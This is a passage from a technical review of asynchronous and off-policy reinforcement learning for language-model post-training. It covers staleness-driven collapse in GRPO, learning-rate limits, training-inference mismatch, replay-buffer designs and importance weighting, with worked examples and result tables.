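Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* that two versions of the weights differ by the sum of the updates between them, each multiplied by the learning rate, so the distance between the versions depends on the size and direction of the updates as well as their number. For nearby policies, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of that distance. Ten updates in the same direction move the weights ten times as far as one update and produce about 100 times the divergence. Ten updates in unrelated directions move them about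 $\sqrt{10}$ times as far and produce about ten times the divergence, which matches the proportional assumption. Halving the learning rate cuts the divergence at a given age to about a quarter, if the updates otherwise stay the same.

### What happened at ten updates of lag

In an asynchronous system, every batch may be stale, and stale data can damage training suddenly. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH problems with rollouts up to ten updates old. They weighted each response by its whole-response importance ratio, capped at 8, because of the clipping and masking methods they tried, this one had delayed collapse the longest.

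They calculated ESS from the weights in each batch, as $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. If one of eight rollouts has a weight of 5 and the other seven have 0.5, the ESS is 72.25/26.75, or about 2.7. During the run, the ESS as a fraction of the batch declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the generating policy and the current one rose sharply, and training reward and validation accuracy dropped abruptly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K at a lag of 12 failed in the same way.

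Huang and colleagues explain the collapse by a mismatch between noise and step size. When a few rollouts dominate, the gradient is about as noisy as one from a batch of that few, but the optimiser still takes a step suited to the full batch. Their remedy, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), shrinks the step:

$$\eta_{\mathrm{eff}}=\eta\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{ESS\ fraction\ of\ this\ batch}}{\mathrm{ESS\ fraction\ of\ a\ fresh\ batch}}}$$

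If a fresh batch has an ESS fraction of 0.9 and the current one has 0.1, the learning rate falls to a third. The square root comes from a common rule for Adam-family optimisers that a batch four times as large supports twice the learning rate. VCPO keeps the cap of 8 on the weights in the loss but calculates ESS from the uncapped weights, because capping would inflate it.

The second part of VCPO changes the *baseline*, the reward level against which the method judges each rollout. GRPO uses the group's mean reward. For weighted rollouts, the baseline that minimises the variance is

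$$b^*=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\|g_i\|^2R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\|g_i\|^2}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward and $g_i$ the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. Imagine four rollouts with equal gradient sizes. Two are correct, with weights of 3 and 1, and two are wrong, with weights of 1 each. The mean reward is 0.5, so the heavy rollout would enter the update with a strength of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The new baseline is 10/12 ≈ 0.83, which cuts that to 0.5. Calculating it added 19% to the time per step and 14% to memory use.

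| Test | Lag | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

The saving in GPU time is largest on AIME, but only part of it comes from asynchrony. GPU time per step fell by 45%, and the VCPO run also stopped at 220 steps instead of 300. VCPO stayed stable at lags of up to 128 updates, although the speed gains levelled off at a lag of ten.

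The experiments, on dense models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, show convincingly that ESS is a useful warning sign of collapse. They are less decisive about the cause, because VCPO also lowers the learning rate just as collapse becomes likely. Some of the benefit may come simply from making smaller updates.

### Lag and learning rate together

Song and colleagues tested the role of the learning rate directly. They ran plain GRPO, with no extra correction for staleness, and copied the trainer's weights to the generators every $S$ updates. The lag therefore climbed from 0 to $S-1$ and then reset. They crossed three values of $S$ with four constant learning rates on two Llama models, of 1 and 3 billion parameters, training on MATH. Both models collapsed after the same number of updates in every setting:

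| Updates between weight copies ($S$) | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on $S$ multiplied by the learning rate. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. The number of updates before a collapse depended only on the learning rate and equaled 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ divided by it. For Qwen3-8B, tested only at $S=16$, the number of updates was also inversely proportional to the learning rate, but the constant was twice as large.

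The times in the table agree exactly partly because the measurement was coarse. Song and colleagues dated a collapse by the first copied version of the policy that showed it, so at $S=32$ a recorded time of 32 could mean any point in the first 32 updates. Most settings also had only one run, although three seeds of the 3B model at $S=32$ gave identical times. The broad pattern is still informative, particularly for pilot runs. At $S=32$ and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the run collapsed at update 320, so a 200-update pilot would have looked healthy. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, a run lasted about 1,400 updates without trouble. Lowering the learning rate can remove the instability or only delay it, and finding out which requires a run of the intended length.

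Song and colleagues suggest a coarse sweep to find the boundary, then lowering the learning rate in proportion whenever $S$ increases. A lower learning rate usually means slower learning per update, so copying weights half as often helps only if the extra throughput makes up for it.

### Gradients that keep pointing the same way

Collapse also shows up in the direction of the updates. *GAC* (Xu, Su et al., 2026) measured the cosine between consecutive gradients, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they point the same way. In synchronous training of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH, the cosine stayed near 0. With rollouts 8, 16 and 32 updates old, it became large and erratic, and training then collapsed around steps 220, 150 and 130 respectively. The cosine spiked around step 180 at a lag of 8 and rose as early as step 80 at a lag of 16.

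Their explanation is a feedback loop in which stale rollouts bias each gradient towards the previous one, so successive updates reinforce each other and the policy overshoots. Their method, Gradient Alignment Control (GAC), measures the cosine similarity between the current and previous gradients. GAC leaves the gradient unchanged if the cosine is below a lower threshold and skips the update if it is above an upper one. In between, it shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous gradient and leaves the rest unchanged. With a lower threshold of 0.05 and a cosine of 0.20, for example, GAC would cut that part to a quarter of its size. On Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, GAC kept training stable at lags where plain GRPO often collapsed.

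The cosine is less reliable as an early warning. When Song and colleagues logged it near their stability boundary, it fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only as the reward was about to drop. The two groups' results also differ on timing, as longer lag led to earlier collapse in Xu and colleagues' runs but not in the Llama runs. The effect in Xu and colleagues' runs was modest, with four times the lag shortening the time to collapse by about 40%, and the set-ups differ in model and in whether the lag resets.

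### Where rollouts age

A rollout can become stale while the model is generating it or while it waits for the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of staleness. Suppose the model writes the first half of a response with version 10 of the weights and the second half with version 12, and the trainer uses the response at version 15. The average token is one version old when generation finishes, and the response ages three more versions while it waits, so its total staleness is 4.

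The distinction matters because waiting is largely avoidable. In Li and colleagues' unfiltered runs on Qwen3-8B, generators produced rollouts faster than the trainer could use them, so the pool of finished rollouts grew. The waiting part of staleness rose, while the generation part stayed fairly level. The backlog didn't increase throughput, because the trainer was already busy. The average wait, in updates, is the pool size divided by the number of rollouts that leave the pool per update. If 512 rollouts are waiting and 128 leave per update, the average wait is about four updates.

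Li and colleagues' method, PACE, discards more rollouts when the pool exceeds a target size and stops discarding them when the pool shrinks. To choose which to discard, it counts waiting time in full but gives less weight to generation time when the updated policy still assigns similar probabilities to the text already written. Without this adjustment, PACE would mostly discard long responses, which tend to come from harder problems. PACE matched synchronous training on six mathematics benchmarks with 47.1% less GPU time.

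Their experiments also show a milder effect of lag than collapse. Raising the maximum age allowed for rollouts slowed early learning, most clearly at a maximum of 8.

### Stale data from an up-to-date model

Even a rollout with a staleness of zero can be off-policy. Most systems generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and calculate gradients with another, such as Megatron. Both load the same weights, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the programs differ in numerical precision, low-level code and the order in which they add numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds at each step, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, and the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical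 difference can change which subnetworks the model picks.

Two ratios separate this effect from ordinary drift. Suppose the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.10, and the training program, with the same weights, gives it 0.08. After several updates, the training program gives it 0.12. The mismatch ratio is 0.08/0.10 = 0.8 and the update ratio is 0.12/0.08 = 1.5. Their product, 1.2, looks harmless because the two larger discrepancies partly cancel.

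Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, came across the mismatch between training and inference when four GRPO runs crashed. The runs were training Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with tools, using 1,024 rollouts per step. Some made only one update per batch, which is on-policy by the usual definition, but their gradients exploded too, so the researchers suspected the software rather than the algorithm. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the mismatch contributes to collapse. It compares ordinary training with a system built to remove the mismatch, and finds that the mismatch alone is a significant factor in triggering collapse.

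Teams sometimes generate rollouts in 8-bit precision to save time, knowing that this makes the mismatch larger. Fakoor and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base in 16-bit precision on rollouts generated in 8-bit. No rollout was stale, but by iteration 30 the model trained with GRPO scored below the untrained model on all five benchmarks. The model trained with their own method, which adjusts the weight cap to each batch's ESS, stayed above the untrained model.

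*FP8-RL* (2026) lists several remedies. A team can cap or drop tokens with extreme ratios, record which subnetworks the generator used and use the same ones in training, make the two programs' results identical bit for bit, or run both in a 16-bit format with finer rounding. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the size of the mismatch changes during training, so a single check at the start of a run isn't enough. Its remedy is to halve the learning rate at regular intervals, so slower updates also help with this source of off-policy data.

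### Limits in published training runs

Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* (2025) gives an unusually complete example of a staleness limit. The company trained a model of more than 100 billion parameters on responses of up to 65,536 tokens. Generators received new weights in the middle of a response and continued from there, so several versions of the model could produce parts of one rollout. The system discarded any rollout produced by more than eight versions. Each step took about 1,500 seconds, and would have taken more than twice as long without these updates. By this description, the limit counts versions during generation and doesn't cover the time a rollout spends waiting afterwards.

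More recent reports describe tighter limits. *Motif 3* (2026) allows data up to one optimiser step old, discards anything older and makes the trainer wait if it runs short of data. *T1* (2026), on training agents that work in a computer terminal, fixes the lag at exactly one for its 122-billion-parameter runs. Its system also supports unlimited lag, but the team did not use that mode at this scale. *Laminar* (2025) sets no limit and reports that staleness typically stays under 3, but it measures staleness when generation finishes, which leaves out any later wait.

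Age limits don't transfer well between systems, so a published limit is a starting point for a sweep. INTELLECT-3's developers used an age limit of eight with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and called the training extremely stable. Song and colleagues copied weights every eight updates at the same learning rate, and their Llama models collapsed after 32 updates. INTELLECT-3 was a far larger model trained with a different optimiser, and its training ignored tokens whose importance ratio fell outside 0.5 to 5.

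A strict limit can also skew the training data toward shorter responses, as *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns, because long responses are usually staler. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. The system records the policy version that generated each token and keeps a rollout if a large enough fraction of its tokens is recent. It excludes the older tokens from the loss, so the recent part of a long response still contributes. Each batch also draws from every band of response lengths.

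A team can instead set the limit from measured drift. To keep 64 rollouts worth at least 32 fresh ones, the total KL divergence must be below $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, or about 0.00035 per token for 2,000-token responses. The stricter exponent from the two-way example halves this to about 0.00017. If measured drift grows by 0.00005 per token with each update, the limit is three updates under the stricter exponent and about seven under the looser one. These limits are conservative for methods that weight tokens separately, which is probably why INTELLECT-3 could use much longer responses with a limit of eight.

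### What to log

The generator should save the policy version and the probability of every token it writes, because several of these signals depend on them.

| Signal | What it warns of |
|---|---|
| ESS from whole-response ratios, before any cap | A few rollouts are dominating the update. In Huang and colleagues' runs, this fell before the reward did. |
| KL divergence per token between the generating and current policies | The policy has drifted. Longer responses tolerate less drift per token. |
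| Ratio between the two programs' probabilities at identical weights | The software mismatch is growing, even if no data is stale. |
| Staleness from generation and from waiting, with pool size | Rising waiting time means generators are outpacing the trainer. |
| Length of admitted and discarded rollouts | The age limit is filtering out long responses. |
| Cosine between consecutive gradients | Stale updates are reinforcing each other. A low value does not rule out collapse. |
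| Gradient norm | A sudden spike means collapse is imminent or under way. |
| Learning rate summed over all updates | The run is nearing the total at which earlier runs with similar settings collapsed. |
| Training reward and held-out accuracy | A sharp, lasting fall confirms collapse, usually too late to prevent it. |

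## Choosing what to store, sample and discard

Even a strict age limit can leave thousands of old rollouts. A team still has to decide what to save with each one, which to train on and when to delete them. In several of the experiments below, replay with a poor selection rule did worse than no replay.

### What to save with each rollout

Ma and colleagues built FreshPER (Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay), a replay method for agents. Each buffer entry contains a complete episode, including the environment's replies, along with the behaviour policy's log-probability for every token, the reward, the collection step and a sampling priority. The log-probabilities are the hardest to recover later, because the team would have to keep the old weights and run them again. The collection step gives the episode's age, and saving the reward avoids a second call to the verifier.

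These fields take up little memory. At four bytes per token ID and four per log-probability, a rollout of 8,192 tokens takes 64 KiB, and 50,000 of them take about 3.3 GB. The total is this small because the buffer keeps only the log-probability of each chosen token. The full distribution over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would take about 4.9 GB for a single rollout. Memory can still become a problem if the buffer grows with the number of prompts. A storage test in *DyJR* (2026) kept 64 rollouts for each of 100,000 prompts, and the token IDs alone took up 196 GiB.

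*Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) stores whole groups of rollouts with their original advantages, because GRPO compares each rollout with its group. It stores only groups that contain both successes and failures.

This filter needs a carefully chosen success threshold when the reward has several parts. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, a correct answer earned 0.9 and correct formatting earned 0.1. Park and Chang first counted any reward above zero as a success. Once the model had learned the format, almost every answer counted as a success, so the filter rejected many groups that mixed right and wrong answers, and fewer groups entered the buffer over time. The filter also admitted groups with no correct answers if their formatting varied. Counting only rewards of 0.9 or more as successes fixed both problems and raised training scores early in the run.

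### Recent, high-scoring or varied rollouts

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, compared several simple selection rules. Their method, Replay-Enhanced Policy Optimization (RePO), generates eight fresh answers per prompt and, in the last of three passes through the data, adds earlier answers to the same prompt. They trained on 1,024 problems and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

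| Which old answers to replay | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 38.4 |
| Random | 30.6 | 35.4 |
| All | 23.8 | 41.5 |
| Most recent | 35.8 | 42.3 |
| Highest reward | 28.4 | 43.6 |
| Highest variance in reward | 29.4 | 36.5 |

Choosing the most recent answers was the only rule that raised both models' scores by several points. Even these answers were fairly old, because with 32 prompts per batch, each prompt came up only about every 32 steps.

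In practice, the high-reward rule selects harder prompts. RePO calculates advantages for the old answers separately from the fresh ones, and its rewards are 0 or 1. If the eight selected answers are all correct or all wrong, their advantages are zero. The rule therefore provides a signal only for prompts with at least one but fewer than eight stored successes.

The size of RePO's benefit is uncertain. In the RePO paper's main comparison, the 1.5B model scores 17.4 without replay and gains 18.4 points with it. The table above gives the same model 28.2 without replay, which would reduce the gain to 7.6 points. *Buffer Matters* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran RePO on a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where it scored 50.5, slightly below GRPO's 51.6.

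### Successes from an earlier run

*RLEP* trains a model until it converges, then restarts training and replays only the converged model's correct answers. After a first run of 400 steps, the researchers sampled 64 answers per question, kept the correct ones and required at least two per question. The second run trained the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 16 fresh answers and two replayed correct ones for each question.

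The two replayed successes matter most on questions the model can't yet solve. If all 16 fresh answers are wrong, the replayed ones raise the mean reward from zero to 2/18, so each success gets an advantage of about +2.83 and each failure about −0.35.

RLEP reached the baseline's best accuracy on AIME 2024 by step 135, while the baseline took 380 steps. Peak accuracy rose from 38.2% to 39.9% on AIME 2024, from 19.8% to 22.3% on AIME 2025 and from 77.0% to 82.2% on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition. The 135 steps don't include the 400 that produced the successes, so RLEP saves time only if a team already has a finished run to draw on. *DyJR* includes a rerun on a different model, Qwen3-4B, where RLEP averaged 31.8 and GRPO 29.8 over three runs each.

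RLEP found that adding failed answers to the pool made no measurable difference. It suggests that mistakes vary too much between models and stages of training for old ones to be useful. The failed answers came from a fully trained model, so the result may not apply to mistakes the current model made a few steps ago.

### Returning to hard prompts

When a model fails a problem, the failed rollouts may be worthless while the problem itself is still worth another attempt. Wan and colleagues use this in Batch Adaptation Policy Optimization, which builds each training batch from three sources:

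- Fresh groups with both right and wrong answers.
- Hard prompts, where at most one answer in eight was correct. Every five steps, the current model tries up to 128 of them again, and the new answers enter the batch if more than one in eight, but not all, are correct.
- Stored groups of middling accuracy from the last three steps, which fill any remaining space. The accepted range rises from between 1/8 and 2/8 correct to between 4/8 and 5/8 as the model's average accuracy improves.

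Groups with middling success rates are preferred because the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, $p(1-p)$, is largest when the success rate $p$ is one half. Wan and colleagues show that their lower bound on policy improvement is tightest at that rate.

On five mathematics benchmarks, the distilled 1.5B model averaged 56.0 with this method, using 733,000 rollouts, and 51.6 with GRPO, using 677,000. DAPO, which generates extra groups until it has enough with mixed results, reached 54.2 but used 1.92 million rollouts. Among the problems in a subset of the training data that the model had initially failed on all eight tries, the method improved results on 31% and GRPO on 19%. Training took about 14% longer than with GRPO on mathematics but less time on the other two tasks.

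Wan and colleagues also removed each kind of old data in turn:

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B model | Geometry3K, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.4 | 39.8 |
| Full method | 60.3 | 43.2 |
| Without retried hard prompts | 47.8 | 33.8 |
| Without stored middling groups | 51.6 | 36.0 |

Removing the retried prompts hurt performance more on both tasks. The groups for these prompts contain only new answers from the current model, so much of the benefit of this "off-policy" method seems to come from on-policy data. The ablation doesn't completely isolate the effect of selection, because removing a source can also shrink the batch.

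A simpler design, *prompt replay*, stores prompts and their recent success rates but none of the rollouts. The current model answers each chosen prompt again, so the data has no replay staleness and the buffer needs no log-probabilities. This can't make an individual rollout cheaper, but it can reduce the number of groups that provide no signal. With eight independent answers, the chance of getting a mixed group is

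$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

which is 99% when the success rate is 50%, 57% when it is 10% or 90%, and only 15% when it is 2%. The main risk is training on the same few prompts too often, so a team would probably need a minimum gap between uses and a limit on repeats. Success rates also go out of date as the model improves.

### Returning to a promising start

A rollout can begin well and still fail. Suppose an early version of the model, asked for the number of divisors of 360, correctly writes $360=2^3\times3^2\times5$, then adds 4, 3 and 2 instead of multiplying them. Because the answer is wrong, GRPO lowers the probability of every token in the rollout, including the useful factorisation. By the time the model is able to finish the solution correctly, it may rarely start with the factorisation.

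*Retrospective replay* saves such beginnings. *RLEP* describes a version by Dou and colleagues (2025), which uses PPO's critic to identify promising states from early training so the model can return to them later. In the example, the buffer would store the prompt and the factorisation, and a later version of the model would write the rest, so only the beginning would be off-policy.

GRPO has no critic to identify a promising partial answer. A team could instead generate several continuations from one and count how many succeed, but that uses some of the generation compute that replay is meant to save.

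### Priorities that fade with age

Ma and colleagues designed FreshPER to fix a problem with ordinary prioritised replay. A rollout that looked valuable when the system collected it keeps its high priority even after the policy has moved on, so old rollouts can dominate the training data. FreshPER reduces the priority as the rollout ages:

$$p_i=(|r_i|+\epsilon)\,e^{-\Delta_i/\tau},\qquad P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

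Here $r_i$ is the reward, $\Delta_i$ is the rollout's age in updates, $\tau$ is the decay constant and $P(i)$ is the probability of sampling the rollout. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives rollouts with zero reward some chance of selection. With right-or-wrong rewards, the formula therefore strongly favours successes. It also favours failures with large negative rewards, because it uses the reward's absolute value.

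The priority halves every $\tau\ln2$ updates, or about 347 at the default $\tau$ of 500. The sampling weight takes about 578 updates to halve, because the exponent $\alpha=0.6$ flattens differences between priorities.

Ma and colleagues tested FreshPER on eight tasks with REINFORCE++, a method that, like GRPO, needs no critic. After training on each fresh batch, the system trained on two batches from the buffer. Six of the tasks, one of them at two levels of difficulty, supplied the main results:

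| Task | Model size | On-policy | Prioritised replay without decay | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 7B | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME mathematics | 7B | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle), simple | 0.5B | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban, hard | 0.5B | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| FrozenLake (grid navigation), text | 0.5B | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake, images | 3B | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
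| Geometry questions with diagrams | 3B | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

Sokoban scores run from −1 to 3, and the other figures are success rates. Prioritised replay without decay always did worse than on-policy training, despite the extra updates. FreshPER always scored best, although its lead on text FrozenLake and geometry was tiny.

The other two tasks were controls, and neither showed a gain. All three methods reached the best possible score on CliffWalking, a simple navigation task, and on-policy training got there fastest. On GSM8K, the model already solved more than 93% of the problems, and every method levelled off around 97%.

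A test of the decay constant on simple Sokoban gives the clearest evidence for decay. The peak score was 2.30 with $\tau=500$, 1.50 with $\tau=1000$ and −0.90 with $\tau=1500$, about as bad as with no decay. In the main comparison, prioritised replay without decay used importance weights to correct for uneven sampling and FreshPER didn't, so the weights could account for some of the difference. The $\tau=1500$ run failed without them, which makes that explanation less likely.

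The results for text FrozenLake are inconsistent. FreshPER scores 0.305 in the main results, but 0.266, 0.336 and 0.328 with the three constants in the decay test. The paper also reports that all three beat the on-policy baseline, but 0.266 is below the baseline of 0.297 in the main table.

Each of these figures is the highest score reached during a single run, on a model of at most 7 billion parameters. The size of some gains is also hard to explain. The image FrozenLake run lasted 100 steps, so even counting three updates per step, one fresh and two replayed, its oldest rollouts would have had about 70% of a new rollout's sampling weight. A decay that mild seems unlikely to raise the score from 0.250 to 0.630 by itself. The 0.5B models and the AIME run also used settings chosen for replay, including tighter limits on advantages, which may have lowered the on-policy baseline's scores. The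 search and image tasks used ordinary settings.

### Measuring drift directly

Park and Chang measure how far the policy has moved instead of relying on the data's age. Their method, Headroom-Drift Replay, ranks stored groups by how much the model could still learn from them, then rejects those on which the policy has changed too much.

*Headroom* is the average, over all tokens in a group, of

$$h=\begin{cases}1-\pi(a) & \text{if the advantage is positive}\\ \pi(a) & \text{if the advantage is negative}\end{cases}$$

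where $\pi(a)$ is the token's probability. A token with probability 0.2 in a correct answer has a headroom of 0.8, because training could still raise its probability by that much. In a wrong answer, its headroom is 0.2.

This score probably favours hard prompts. Models usually give high probability to the tokens they write, so tokens in correct answers have little headroom and tokens in wrong answers have a lot. If the average token probability is 0.9 and all answers are equally long, a group with one correct answer in eight scores 0.8, while a group with seven scores 0.2. On average, Park and Chang's mathematics run replayed groups scoring above 0.8 about twice each and groups scoring below 0.8 fewer than 0.5 times each.

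*Drift* is the average squared change in log-probability since the policy generated the group:

$$\mathrm{Drift}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\left[\log\pi_\theta(a_t)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}(a_t)\right]^2$$

Here $\mathcal T$ is the set of tokens in the group, $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the behaviour policy. Squaring stops changes in opposite directions from cancelling out. If one token's probability doubles and another's halves, the average change in log-probability is zero, but the drift is 0.48. A group's headroom can have changed by at most the square root of the drift, so a drift of 0.01 means a change of at most 0.1.

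At each step, the system goes through the buffer from highest to lowest headroom. It runs the current model on each group, accepts the group if its drift is below a threshold, and stops when it has enough groups. Checking a group takes one forward pass, which uses much less compute than generating new answers token by token.

Park and Chang suggest setting the threshold by running short trials with values ten times apart. On search questions, three settings accepted 6.4%, 40.2% and 94.4% of the groups checked. Only the middle one was selective while keeping the replayed data close to the current policy.

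They compared the method with GRPO and with replaying the most recent groups, using a 1.5B model for mathematics and a 3B model for search. The table gives average accuracy over 32 answers and the score for the best of the 32, both as percentages:

| Method | Maths, mean | Maths, best of 32 | Search, mean | Search, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.56 | 54.94 | 31.96 | 41.69 |
| GRPO, 50% more fresh rollouts | 33.44 | 55.59 | 32.12 | 41.60 |
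| Most recent groups | 31.17 | 41.66 | 35.48 | 46.23 |
| Batch Adaptation Policy Optimization | 34.69 | 58.95 | – | – |
| Headroom-Drift Replay | 35.33 | 55.65 | 35.77 | 48.79 |

How much careful selection helped depended on the task. On mathematics, replaying recent groups hurt performance badly, especially the score for the best of 32 answers, while Headroom-Drift Replay improved on GRPO. On search, replaying recent groups gave more than nine tenths of Headroom-Drift Replay's improvement in the mean score. Each step of Headroom-Drift Replay took 166 seconds on search, compared with 197 seconds for GRPO with 50% more fresh rollouts.

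The "Recent" rule was also extreme here, because each step added more groups to the buffer than the next step drew, so every replayed group came from the step before. Headroom-Drift Replay used groups from one to seven steps old, 44% of them at least three steps old. This wider mix may have helped with variety, but Batch Adaptation Policy Optimization still did better on the best of 32 answers in mathematics.

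The ranking of methods also changes between studies. ExGRPO, which selects old successes by the model's accuracy on the prompt and the answer's entropy, scored 31.39 on Park and Chang's mathematics average, below GRPO, but beat GRPO by 2.8 points in *DyJR*'s three-run comparison.

### When to delete old rollouts

Most of these methods delete the oldest entries first. This takes almost no compute, whereas deleting by drift would require running the current model on the whole buffer. But a full buffer may contain little usable data. Late in Park and Chang's mathematics run, the system had to search much further through the buffer and sometimes couldn't find enough acceptable groups.

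A buffer can instead delete the entry with the lowest priority, which for FreshPER means one that is old, unrewarding or both. Ma and colleagues give this rule when they describe the system, but in their list of settings the buffer deletes the oldest entry. The difference may not have affected their results much, because the 50,000-entry buffer would have taken about 390 steps to fill if each step added 128 rollouts, and no run lasted longer than 400 steps.

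*DyJR* gives the most direct evidence on how long to keep data. Its method uses stored successes to discourage the policy from abandoning recent solutions, without rewarding those solutions again. On six mathematics benchmarks, a shorter maximum age worked better:

| Maximum age | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 34.1 |
| 16 steps | 32.9 |
| 32 steps | 31.7 |
| 64 steps | 30.9 |
| No replay (GRPO) | 29.8 |

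The figures for 8 steps and for GRPO are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs. Each step contained 36 updates, so a limit of 8 steps allowed data up to 288 updates old. This limit is far higher than those in most of the asynchronous systems described earlier, although those systems train directly on their stale rollouts.

The best age limit also depended on which answers entered the buffer. When the researchers stored answers only from prompts the model had solved on all eight tries, raising the limit from 8 to 32 steps improved accuracy from 30.4 to 31.3. Few answers qualified, so the amount of data seems to have mattered more than its recency.

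Early successes were especially useful, perhaps because the policy loses variety quickly at the start of training. By default, the system stored successes equal to 20% of each step's rollouts for the first 20 steps, then 5%. Storing 5% from the start lowered average accuracy from 34.1 to 31.3. Keeping the rate at 20% throughout gave 34.2, so dropping to 5% after step 20 reduced the buffer's maximum size from about 6,550 rollouts to 1,640 with almost no loss of accuracy.

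## Weighting old data in the gradient

Once the trainer has drawn an old rollout, it has to decide how strongly the rollout should count. Most methods start from the same gradient and multiply it by different weights:

$$g=c\,A\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

Here $y$ is the response, $A$ its advantage, $\pi$ the current policy and $c$ the weight. As before, $\mu$ is the behaviour policy and $w=\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ is the importance ratio of the whole response. With $c=1$, this is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, applied to old data as if it were new.

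### From no correction to full weighting

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show that several methods differ only in the weights they give to successes and failures:

| Method | Weight on a success | Weight on a failure | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | Any adjustment for how the policy has changed |
| Successes only | 1 | 0 | Everything the failures could teach |
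| Full importance weighting | $w$ | $w$ | Precision, because a few rollouts can dominate |
| Truncated weighting | $\min(w,1)$ | $\min(w,1)$ | Extra weight for responses that have become more likely |
| Tapered weighting | 1 | $\min(w,1)$ | The same, plus all correction of the successes |

Only full weighting gives the correct gradient on average, but its effective sample size falls as the policies drift apart. Full weighting can also be slow to recover a good response. If the probability of a correct answer has fallen from 0.20 to 0.01, its weight is only 0.05, just when the model most needs to relearn it. (Yan and colleagues' policy shaping addresses a similar problem for borrowed solutions.)

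Le Roux and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of its own answers to GSM8K problems, about a third of them wrong, and found that full weighting was as accurate as tapered weighting. But full weighting's gradients kept growing as the policy moved away from the data, and only *gradient clipping*, a separate safeguard that shrinks any update above a set size, contained them. When the researchers raised that limit from 1 to 100 and the share of wrong answers to 60%, tapered weighting still improved the model, but full weighting made it worse. After training with full weighting, 31% of the model's answers had unusable reasoning, up from 12% before.

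### Ratios for tokens or whole responses

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and each has an importance ratio of 1.002. The ratio of the whole response is $1.002^{1000}\approx7.4$. A token-level method such as GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by 1.002, while a sequence-level method multiplies each one by 7.4.

A token's own ratio doesn't account for how often the current policy would write the text before it. The prefix ratio, which *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) builds on, corrects for this by multiplying the ratios of all tokens up to that point. The whole-response ratio also corrects for the tokens that follow, which matters because the reward depends on how the response ends. Moving from the whole-response ratio to the prefix ratio, and then to the token ratio, reduces noise but discards part of the correction at each step.

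Clipping and truncation both limit the effect of large ratios, but only truncation keeps the token's gradient. If a token in a correct response has a ratio of 1.5, clipping at 1.2 sets its gradient to zero, while truncation at 1.2 multiplies its gradient by 1.2 instead of 1.5. Under truncation, the token can therefore still push the policy further from the behaviour policy, which clipping prevents.

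Clipping can stop learning early on a fixed dataset. In the Llama 3 8B experiments, PPO with a clipping range of 0.2 made little progress because most of the data soon fell outside that range.

### M2PO and the tokens that clipping removes

*Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tests whether training on stale data fails because the data is bad or because clipping wastes it. In its *stale-k* design, the current policy generates rollouts, a buffer holds them for $k$ updates, and the trainer then uses each one once. Each training step makes four updates, so even the "fresh" data is 0 to 3 updates old, and stale-256 data is 256 to 259 updates old. During the first 256 updates, the trainer uses new rollouts from the untrained base model. The design doesn't reduce the number of rollouts generated, but it keeps staleness nearly constant after the start, which makes the effect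 of staleness easy to see.

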